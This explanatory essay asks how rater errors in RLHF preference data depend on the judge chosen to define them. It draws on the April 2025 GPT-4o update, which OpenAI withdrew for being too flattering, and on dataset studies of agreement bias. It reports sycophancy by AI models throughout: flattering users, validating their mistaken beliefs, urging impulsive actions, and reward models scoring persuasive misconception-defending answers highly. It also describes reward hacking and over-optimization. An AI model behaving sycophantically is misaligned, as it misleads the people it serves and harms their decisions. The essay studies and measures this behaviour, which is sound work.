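# Which idealized human judgment defines a rater error in preference data

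## Rater errors and the judges used to define them

Developers train AI assistants partly on human choices. A *rater*, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The stored picks are *preference data*. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses this data to train a model to give answers that raters would probably prefer.

Raters do not always pick the answer that serves them best. Some picks favor flattery, agreement with what the user already believes, or careful vagueness, and a model trained on enough of those picks will tend to produce more of the same. Raters who report which answer they prefer have done what they were asked, so a pick is an error only if some better-placed judge would have picked the other answer. That judge might be the same person after some thought, the same person with the facts, an expert, or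 whoever later had to live with the advice. When these judges disagree, the number of errors in the data depends on which one is used to define them.

In an invented example, a founder asks an assistant to review a business plan that mistakenly leaves out shipping costs, so every sale loses money. Answer A praises the plan, Answer B points out the mistake, and Answer C says that success depends on many factors. A hundred raters, each imagining themselves in the founder's place, compare A with B, and 60 choose A.

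### From a choice to a training signal

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a second model on it, called a *reward model*. This model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters are more likely to prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

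RLHF is older than ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 made it widely known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each choice, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. People can recognize a good backflip without knowing how to program one. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that people can similarly say which of two written answers is better long before they could write the better one.

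The reward model saves human time. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model's predictions covered the rest. So most of what the trained system learns about quality is extrapolated from a small number of human choices, and a habit shared by the raters can spread to prompts that no rater saw.

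Recording a choice also discards much of the information behind it. Lambert notes that raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point preference scale with no option for a tie, but almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A rater who slightly prefers A then counts as much as one who is appalled by A. The record also omits the reason for the choice. Some of the founder's 60 admirers may have missed the costing mistake, and others may have noticed B's complaint and not wanted to hear it, but their records are identical.

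### What the Bradley-Terry model counts as noise

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If y and y' are two answers and r(y) and r(y') are their scores, the probability that a rater picks y is

P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y'))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the formula allows. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer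 wins. For the founder's pair alone, the best fit to 60 picks for A and 40 against is a lead for A of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Lambert describes recorded preferences in the model as a "noisy reflection" of underlying strengths. The signal is the strength of each answer, which the formula recovers from the share of raters who pick it, and the noise is the disagreement among raters. On this reading, each of the hundred raters had a 60% chance of choosing A, and 40 chose B by chance because the two answers are fairly close in strength.

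Noise of this kind does limited harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes simulated raters noisier by dividing every score gap by a "temperature", and calculates that at a temperature of 2, raters who would have labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time. The better answer still wins, but by a smaller margin. Christiano and colleagues accounted for another kind of error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. Neither kind consistently favors one style of answer, so both tend to average out with enough data. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what noiseless raters would have given, but the trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly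 looser fit.

A bias that raters share does not average out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions push raters toward emotionally validating answers, and they calculate the effect this would have. They have no direct evidence for the hypothesis yet, but the calculation applies to any shared bias. If the bias raises the proportion of raters choosing one answer from 50% to 53%, the fitted reward gap between the two answers moves from zero to about 0.12. The reward model cannot distinguish this gap from a real difference in quality, and optimization can then enlarge it.

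In a simulation, one can define rater errors as the noise and identify them from the fitted model, because the researcher set the true scores and a wrong label is one that favors the lower-scored response. With human raters, nobody has the true scores, only the votes. For a single pair, the fitted score follows the majority, so this definition makes the minority wrong by construction. In the founder's case, it counts as errors the 40 votes from people who preferred to hear about the shipping costs.

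The noise reading can also be false. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, lists two ways in which real choices break the Bradley-Terry assumption. First, preferences can be cyclic when different qualities decide different comparisons. A rater might take A over B because it is kinder, B over C because it says something definite, and C over A because it doesn't gush, and no three scores can reproduce those choices. Second, raters can differ in what they want. Perhaps 60 of the hundred would choose A every time and 40 would choose B every time, with no chance involved. The survey cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such hidden groups, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

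### Error relative to a stated judge

We can instead define rater errors relative to a named judge, J, called the *standard*. A recorded choice is a *rater error* under J if J would have chosen the other answer from the same pair, and the error rate under J is the share of comparisons that contain such an error. The same dataset can therefore have a different error rate under each standard, even though its records are unchanged.

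*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a reason to think we can't simply say which of a rater's choices were mistakes. It models a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything (biases included) that turns wants into actions. It then shows that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A rater who picks A may want praise and be good at choosing it, want the truth and be bad at choosing it, or want to avoid praise and get every choice backwards. The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because if complexity is measured by the length of the shortest program, the explanation with all the wants reversed is about as simple as the sensible one.

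Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns an agent in a formal environment whose behavior the observer knows perfectly. Clicks on pairs of answers provide much less information, so the problem can hardly be easier there. They argue that choosing between competing explanations of the behavior requires a "normative" assumption, which observation alone cannot supply. Choosing J means making such an assumption, and who is entitled to make it is a further question. The choice is not therefore arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions.

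Four standards cover most of what people mean when they say that a rater got it wrong.

| Standard | Whose choice is correct | What it changes in the actual rater | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective judgment | The rater's, after careful thought, if they would still stand by it | Attention and deliberation | The facts available to the rater |
| Informed judgment | The rater's, with the relevant facts and time to use them | Knowledge and time | The rater's values |
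| Expert judgment | That of people trained in the subject | The person, and with the person their knowledge and tastes | The prompt and the two answers |
| Long-run judgment | That of the person affected, once the consequences have appeared | The moment of judging, and what has happened by then | Whose life the answer bears on |

Under the reflective and informed standards, each rater has their own corrected choice, so two raters can make opposite choices on the same pair without either being in error. An expert panel gives one verdict per pair, so whenever two raters disagree, one of them is in error.

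The informed standard has the longest history in writing on AI. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their behavior from those they would have if they were rational and informed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they may be misinformed, harmful, or limited to what a person thinks they can get. The case for the informed standard is strong when a choice depends on a missing fact, and most choices may be of this kind. According to *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), further context could reverse the judgment in many and perhaps most preference questions. Still, Gabriel sees two problems with the standard. It requires applying a "corrective lens or filter" to the observed choices, which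 means going beyond the data. And a fully informed person could still want almost anything, including things that would hurt them.

Reflection concerns the preferences people have about their own preferences, an idea Lambert cites from the economist Albert Hirschman. A person can enjoy praise and wish they enjoyed it less, and facts about things like shipping costs don't settle which of those attitudes should decide the comparison.

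Expert verdicts reflect experts' tastes as well as their knowledge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) observes that experts favor technical depth and precise terms, while novices want accessibility and links to familiar ideas. A novice who chooses a readable answer over a dense one therefore makes an error by the expert standard, though the choice may be sensible for a novice.

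The long-run standard has the advantage that people judge an answer after seeing its results. But by then they have changed somewhat since making their choice, and the answer may have contributed to that change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences are layered across different time horizons, that interaction with an AI system partly constructs them, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

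### The business plan under different judges

Suppose the informed judge always picks B because every rater, knowing that the costing mistake is real and that every sale loses money, would rather hear about it. Then all 60 choices of A are errors. But if a rater still wanted praise after learning these facts, choosing A would not be an error, because the informed standard does not change a rater's values.

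Suppose the raters now think it over without learning anything new. They have read B's complaint but can't confirm it. Of the 60 who chose A, 35 decide they should have taken the complaint seriously and would switch to B. The other 25 wanted only encouragement and would choose A again. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between judging something good of its kind and preferring it all things considered. These 25 might well agree that B is the better business feedback and still prefer A. The 40 who chose B stand by it. So the reflective judge finds 35 errors in the same hundred records.

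Training on the corrected choices would give different results too. The raw vote puts A ahead by 0.41. The reflective vote is 25 to 75, which puts B ahead by about 1.10, and the informed vote is unanimous for B. Both corrections reverse the ranking here, but the reflective one would not have done so if 55 of the 60 had wanted only encouragement. The reflective judge would then have found 5 errors, A would still have won by 55 to 45, and a reward model trained on perfectly reflective data would still have rewarded praise for a plan that loses money.

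An experienced investor might think the shipping mistake could be fixed in an afternoon and prefer A because it points out a strong idea that B leaves out. Two years later, the founder might prefer B because the mistake emptied the company's account, or A because the encouragement kept her going until she found the mistake herself.

C says nothing false, so a rater who picks it over B has not been fooled. Under the informed standard, the choice is still an error if the rater would have wanted to be told about the mistake had they known it was there. Under the reflective standard, it is an error unless the rater would still prefer, after thinking about it, not to get a verdict.

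### Bad behavior without rater errors

A model can also flatter or waffle when no rater has erred under any of these standards. One possible cause is a reward model that fits the raters' choices badly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of surface features such as length, jargon and vagueness, reports that these features correlated on average at +0.36 with the verdicts of trained reward models and at −0.12 with human preferences. The reward models therefore tended to favor features that people, if anything, slightly disfavored. Another possible cause is optimization that exploits the reward model's flaws. The language model produces many answers, and training favors the highest-scoring ones, including those whose scores are too high by accident. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising after the score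 from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality, had begun to fall. Relabeling the founder's comparison under a better judge would fix neither problem, because the reward model could still learn to favor long answers and the language model could still learn to write them.

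## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on votes from ChatGPT users. Test users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched it. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it because it was too flattering. The founder's business plan was a hypothetical example, but OpenAI actually had to decide whether many approving votes had misled it.

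### How the votes helped produce a flattering model

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of April 29, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on its own focus on short-term feedback. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the quality of the work do not warrant it. OpenAI gave the technical detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI scores a model's answers during training with several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial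 on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The two answers tie when the thumbs signal has 40% of the weight. The votes are the same in both cases, so the number of rater errors in the thumbs data is also the same under any standard, but only at the higher weight do those errors change which answer the model is trained to favor.

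OpenAI has published neither its weights nor users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". So outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the votes. They also can't count the votes that favored flattery, although researchers can do this with public preference datasets.

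The trained model then did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The test measured thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This is a weak check on a model trained partly on thumbs votes, because a bias toward flattery in the votes can both teach the model to flatter and improve its test results when it does.

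OpenAI also had expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI decided to launch the update based on the favorable numbers, despite the testers' impressions.

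OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided this behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

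In its first post, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", to train the model away from sycophancy, to let more users test models before launch, and to offer a choice of personalities. In its second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give the testers' impressions more influence, and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

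### Four judges of the same votes

We defined rater errors for comparisons between answers, but a user who gives a thumbs-up sees only one. To adapt the definition, we can say that a thumbs-up for a flattering answer is an error under a given standard if that standard's judge would have preferred a less flattering answer to the same message. There are four candidates for this judge in the episode.

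| Judge | What OpenAI had to go on before the rollback | Is a thumbs-up for flattery an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the moment | Votes, side-by-side choices and usage | No, unless the user pressed the wrong button |
| Users over time | Nothing yet for this version | Nobody knows |
| Expert testers | An impression that the model was slightly off | Perhaps, but they did not assess individual votes |
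| The Model Spec | A written rule against sycophancy | Yes, unless the user had asked for flattery |

If rater error is defined by users' judgment in the moment, almost every sincere vote is correct, so this definition can't explain why OpenAI regretted relying on the votes. Users' judgments also differed, since other users disliked the new personality enough to complain, and OpenAI thanked them for speaking up.

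In its first post on the update, OpenAI appealed to users' judgment over time, saying it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change. That may be a good diagnosis, but OpenAI must have had some other basis for rejecting the update. It began the rollback four days after the launch began, before anyone had used the update long enough to make a long-run judgment.

The expert testers' assessment was more accurate than the numbers, but it wasn't expert judgment in the sense we have used. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec and who also rely on taste. Their expertise was in how a model ought to behave, whereas a doctor can judge which of two answers is medically better. They also gave an impression of the whole model, and we can't use a remark that it felt "slightly off" to identify which thumbs-up votes were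 mistaken.

The Model Spec is the clearest of the four standards. OpenAI had addressed sycophancy in it before the update. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the company's aim that its models should act like a "firm sounding board" and not a "sponge that doles out praise". By this standard, a thumbs-up for unwarranted praise is an error, even though nobody asked the user to apply the Model Spec.

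### Long-term satisfaction or OpenAI's own judgment

A sentence in OpenAI's second post fits badly with the first post's promise about long-term user satisfaction. If that satisfaction is the standard, users remain the judges and OpenAI just has to ask them later. But in the second post OpenAI wrote that user feedback is critical but "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Interpreting the feedback also requires OpenAI's own judgment, and it may conclude that people are happy with something that is bad for them.

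Suppose OpenAI collected a year of data and found that users were still delighted with the flattery. If it were committed to long-term satisfaction, it would have to bring the flattering model back, though it could refuse if it trusted its own interpretation instead. Its offer of several personalities suggests a third option, letting each user decide. OpenAI did not say which of these takes priority when they conflict.

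Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits its feedback mechanism, here to maximize "superficial approval". The description fits if the reward was supposed to measure whether ChatGPT had helped people. But OpenAI also wanted to know whether users liked the answers, and the flattering model may have scored well on that measure because users did like them. Calling their approval superficial assumes that some other judge is better than the user in the moment.

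### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Later events look like a test of the long-run standard. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) reports that GPT-4o came back for paying subscribers, some of whom had become attached to it.

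On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model after all. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The model left ChatGPT on February 13, but business, enterprise and education customers could use it in Custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making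 their own replacements.

Some people evidently stayed attached to GPT-4o, which counts against the simple story that people enjoy a flattering assistant for a week and then tire of it. But for several reasons, their loyalty doesn't settle whether the April votes were right.

The people who missed GPT-4o in August were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. The version they missed may still have been flattering. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Silberling (2026) wrote in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it remained the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. But people can love a flattering model for other reasons, and those OpenAI reported were warmth, style and usefulness for creative work.

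The people who asked for GPT-4o back were also self-selected, since those who had grown sick of it had no reason to campaign. The 0.1% figure doesn't show how many people remained attached, because GPT-4o had come back only for paying subscribers, who had to choose it deliberately. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people. It would be 500,000 of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, though the percentage refers to daily choices and comes from nine months later.

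Long-run judgment depends on how an answer turned out, so it is different from attachment to the model. Someone can use GPT-4o happily for a year without discovering that its praise for their business plan was wrong. They might also have come to want praise because they got so much of it. To apply the long-run standard properly, we would have to ask people about particular answers once they know how things turned out, as some experiments on delayed ratings do.

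Other people affected by GPT-4o have reached the opposite conclusion. Silberling notes that the model was at the center of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behavior. These are allegations, and we can't infer from them how common such harm was. Still, the plaintiffs are as entitled to judge the model's long-run consequences as the subscribers who wanted it back. Under the long-run standard, a thumbs-up could easily be correct from one user and an error from another.

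The aftermath is a bigger problem for OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction than for its decision to roll back the update. If the company measures that satisfaction by asking people what they miss or tracking what they keep using, its most sycophantic model can do very well among the people who stay.

### Three jobs a rater might be doing

OpenAI has to decide what feedback is for before it can interpret it correctly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, or holding some authority of their own. The paper is mainly about how developers should choose, instruct and check raters, but each role also implies a different definition of rater error.

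On the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A rater is wrong whenever the designers would have chosen differently. The designers can freely overrule such a choice, because the raters' only purpose was to match the designers' judgment.

On the evidence model, raters help the designers find something out. If the designers want to know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, a rater who gets it wrong has made an error, and the designers can get it wrong too. If they want to know what a community thinks, a rater who honestly reports an unusual opinion has made no error, because the designers are trying to measure the range of opinion. If the designers recruited an unrepresentative group, the error is in the sample. But a rater who is asked what most people would find offensive can be mistaken about the community.

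On the authority model, raters have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. This leaves almost no room for rater error. A decision about which answers are harmful must rest on a reasonable view of harm, but if it does, developers can't dismiss it as wrong, though they can object to how it was made. Coyne thinks raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

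OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, was an early effort to use RLHF to make a language model follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also compared prospective raters' rankings with their own, and generally turned away those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension.

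Anthropic took a different approach to training a helpful and harmless assistant, letting crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit" instead of defining them. Its researchers selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter workers by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. Coyne classes this as evidence, citing the researchers' hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking.

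A rater might prefer the praise for the founder's plan when the researchers would prefer the answer about shipping costs. In the InstructGPT project, this is an error, and an applicant who made enough of them would probably not be hired. In Anthropic's project, the same choice is recorded as one person's view of what is helpful. The rater might still be wrong about what helps founders, but disagreeing with the researchers is not enough to make the choice a mistake.

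Neither project was quite so clear-cut. The InstructGPT raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not easily tell whether this meant by OpenAI's standards, their own or the public's. Anthropic ran a chat channel about hard cases, which let the researchers' views influence the raters' judgments. Coyne's classification of Anthropic is also somewhat doubtful, because its researchers said they aimed to evaluate a training technique, and doing that may not require settling what a rater's choice is evidence of.

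### What the thumbs-up votes were for

Coyne leaves open whether sycophancy comes partly from using raters in the wrong role. The GPT-4o update looks like a good candidate for such a case. A thumbs-up is decent evidence that a user liked an answer, but weaker evidence that the answer was accurate or good for them. Problems start when training treats an answer the user liked as one that was accurate or good for them.

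The votes fit the other two roles poorly. OpenAI neither told ordinary users to imitate its designers nor selected them for their ability to do so. Users also lacked authority in Coyne's sense, because the people who press the buttons are not a random sample of users, let alone of the public, and OpenAI never agreed to be bound by their votes. The subscribers who got GPT-4o restored in August had more influence, but it came from being customers.

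Coyne recommends collecting judgments about each quality separately and giving raters a role suited to it. He would leave style largely to the designers, who may also want evidence of what customers like, and settle factual accuracy by evidence. Flattery needs this separation because it combines a tone with a claim. An assistant that says "What a wonderful plan" sounds warm and also claims that the plan is good. It could sound just as warm while telling the founder about her shipping costs.

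GPT-4o's admirers may well be the right judges of whether they want a warm assistant, even if some of their votes for praise were mistaken. OpenAI still treats users as a guide to tone, and in its *Model Release Notes* it credits their feedback for a March 2026 update that reduced unnecessary caveats. But liking a warm answer doesn't make its claims true, and a single thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user was rating the answer's tone or its accuracy.

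### The standards that OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

One standard by which developers could overrule their users is "user benefit". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for this, and not for revenue or for time that people spend on ChatGPT without benefiting. It lists avoiding sycophancy among the model's defaults, which users can change. So if someone explicitly asks only for encouragement, a flattering answer may be acceptable, and a thumbs-up for it need not be an error. The same vote on the same answer could be an error if the user had asked for an honest review.

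The phrase "user benefit" leaves unclear who decides what benefits the user. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that it wants to maximize users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible, and that it prefers rules users can easily override, to avoid being paternalistic. That is consistent with letting people choose a cheerful personality, but it is less helpful when someone sincerely prefers an assistant that keeps telling them their bad ideas are good.

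Anthropic comes closer to naming a judge in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and to care about people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that kind of reliance on reflection. It also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This is mostly the reflective standard, with some concern for the long run. Under it, the subscribers' attachment to GPT-4o would count in the model's favor only if they would stand by it after thinking it over.

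The two documents probably agree about most flattery. They could differ over a user who has thought about it and still wants the praise. Neither gives a way to find out what that user would think on reflection or what would benefit them, so in practice someone at the company, or a model, has to guess.

A written standard can also change. OpenAI says that the Spec helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and that it treats training that produces the wrong behavior as a serious bug. But it may fix the bug by changing either the behavior or the Spec, and it revises the Spec partly in response to what it learns about users' preferences. This is a sensible way to maintain a rulebook, though it means that a vote can stop being an error because OpenAI has changed its mind, and that users whose votes count as errors under the current Spec have some influence over the next version.

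*SpecEval* (2025) automates the work of checking actual answers against a developer's specification. One model writes prompts to test each statement in the specification, a second answers them, and a third judges whether the answers comply. The study covers 16 models from six developers, and its main results use a developer's own model both to answer and to judge. This is a good way to test whether a company's models are consistent with its stated rules, but a less reassuring check on flattery, because a model that has learned to overrate agreeable answers might overlook the same fault when it judges.

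OpenAI released its own test suite for the Spec in March 2026 and reports broad improvements in compliance over time. An outside measurement of sycophancy is less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and finds that every model gave people more considerations in favor of their position than against it, with only a small, statistically insignificant upward trend since 2024 (p = 0.136). Favoring someone's position is sometimes warranted, since some people are right, but it would be surprising if the people in the study were right often enough to justify this result for every model.

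## Agreement with the user in three preference datasets

Several preference datasets are public, unlike the votes behind the GPT-4o update. Researchers who searched these datasets found a preference for agreement with the user, but it is small on average, and much of it comes from conversations in which the user was right.

### Anthropic's comparisons, analyzed in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the public dataset of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic's project to train a helpful and harmless assistant. They wanted to know which qualities made an answer win. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, and scored each feature +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. The researchers then fitted a model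 that predicts the choice from all the features together:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

Here f₁ to f₂₃ are GPT-4's scores, and each w is the weight of one feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap split into one part per feature. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

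No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's "beliefs, biases, and preferences" consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

The model estimates how much agreeing with the user affects raters' choices between answers that are otherwise alike, including in truthfulness as GPT-4 judged it. So the weight on agreement probably doesn't come only from users being right. But the model gives agreement the same weight in every conversation, so we can't tell whether raters valued it more when the user was wrong. The feature covers agreement with the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, and giving a short answer to someone who wants one isn't flattery.

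In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested only cases where the user was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. The hardest group included claims that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued persuasively for the misconception.

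The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored sycophancy, because another reward model had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction gave no reasons. Corrections that gave reasons usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored below it 45% of the time.

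Crowdworkers then chose between the sycophantic answers and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to other users' misconceptions, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. A rater who believed the sycophantic answer about Georgia's peaches would probably have switched to the correction after seeing the harvest figures, so choosing that answer is an error under the informed standard. It may not be an error under the reflective standard, because thinking harder wouldn't tell the rater how many peaches Georgia produces.

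The effect of training on such choices was mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2: tailoring feedback to what the user liked, and repeating the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. They also used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers to the hardest misconceptions from a model told to be sycophantic. The reward model selected against sycophancy in this test, but much less than it could have. About 75% of the answers it picked were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those picked by an idealized judge that always preferred the truth.

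### Separating users who are right from users who are wrong

Rewarding agreement is harmful only when the model shouldn't agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate these cases from appropriate agreement. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating something the user says when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

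The grader is a language model that first finds the claims in the user's message and labels how well the evidence supports each one. It then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), with soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation in between. Fixed rules combine the two judgments to decide whether the agreement was inappropriate. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, an answer that describes the science as "complex and still debated" counts as implicit agreement with a false claim.

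The team applied the grader to three datasets. Chatbot Arena records votes by ordinary users on an open website, where the two answers usually come from different models. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as the user and chose the more helpful answer. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, people in five countries chose one of four answers. The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded examples. It split the four-way choices in Community Alignment into pairs.

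The main measure is the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won, minus the share in which the less agreeable one won.

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Tie | Winner less agreeable | Gap | Only the winner agreed inappropriately | Only the loser agreed inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
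| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The last two columns come closest to a count of rater errors. In 10.9% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, the voter chose an answer that agreed inappropriately over one that didn't. If all those voters would have preferred the other answer had they known the facts, about one vote in nine was an error under the informed standard. In another 8.8% of pairs, the voter made the opposite choice, so the net preference for inappropriate agreement was about 2 percentage points. Among pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, that answer won 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment.

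About 11% of individual votes are wrong, but the 2-point imbalance between opposite errors matters more for training, because opposite errors largely cancel out.

Raters also avoided answers that wrongly challenged a user. In Chatbot Arena, only the winning answer did this in 2.2% of pairs, and only the losing answer did in 6.3%. Some of the general preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of assistants that correct people who are right.

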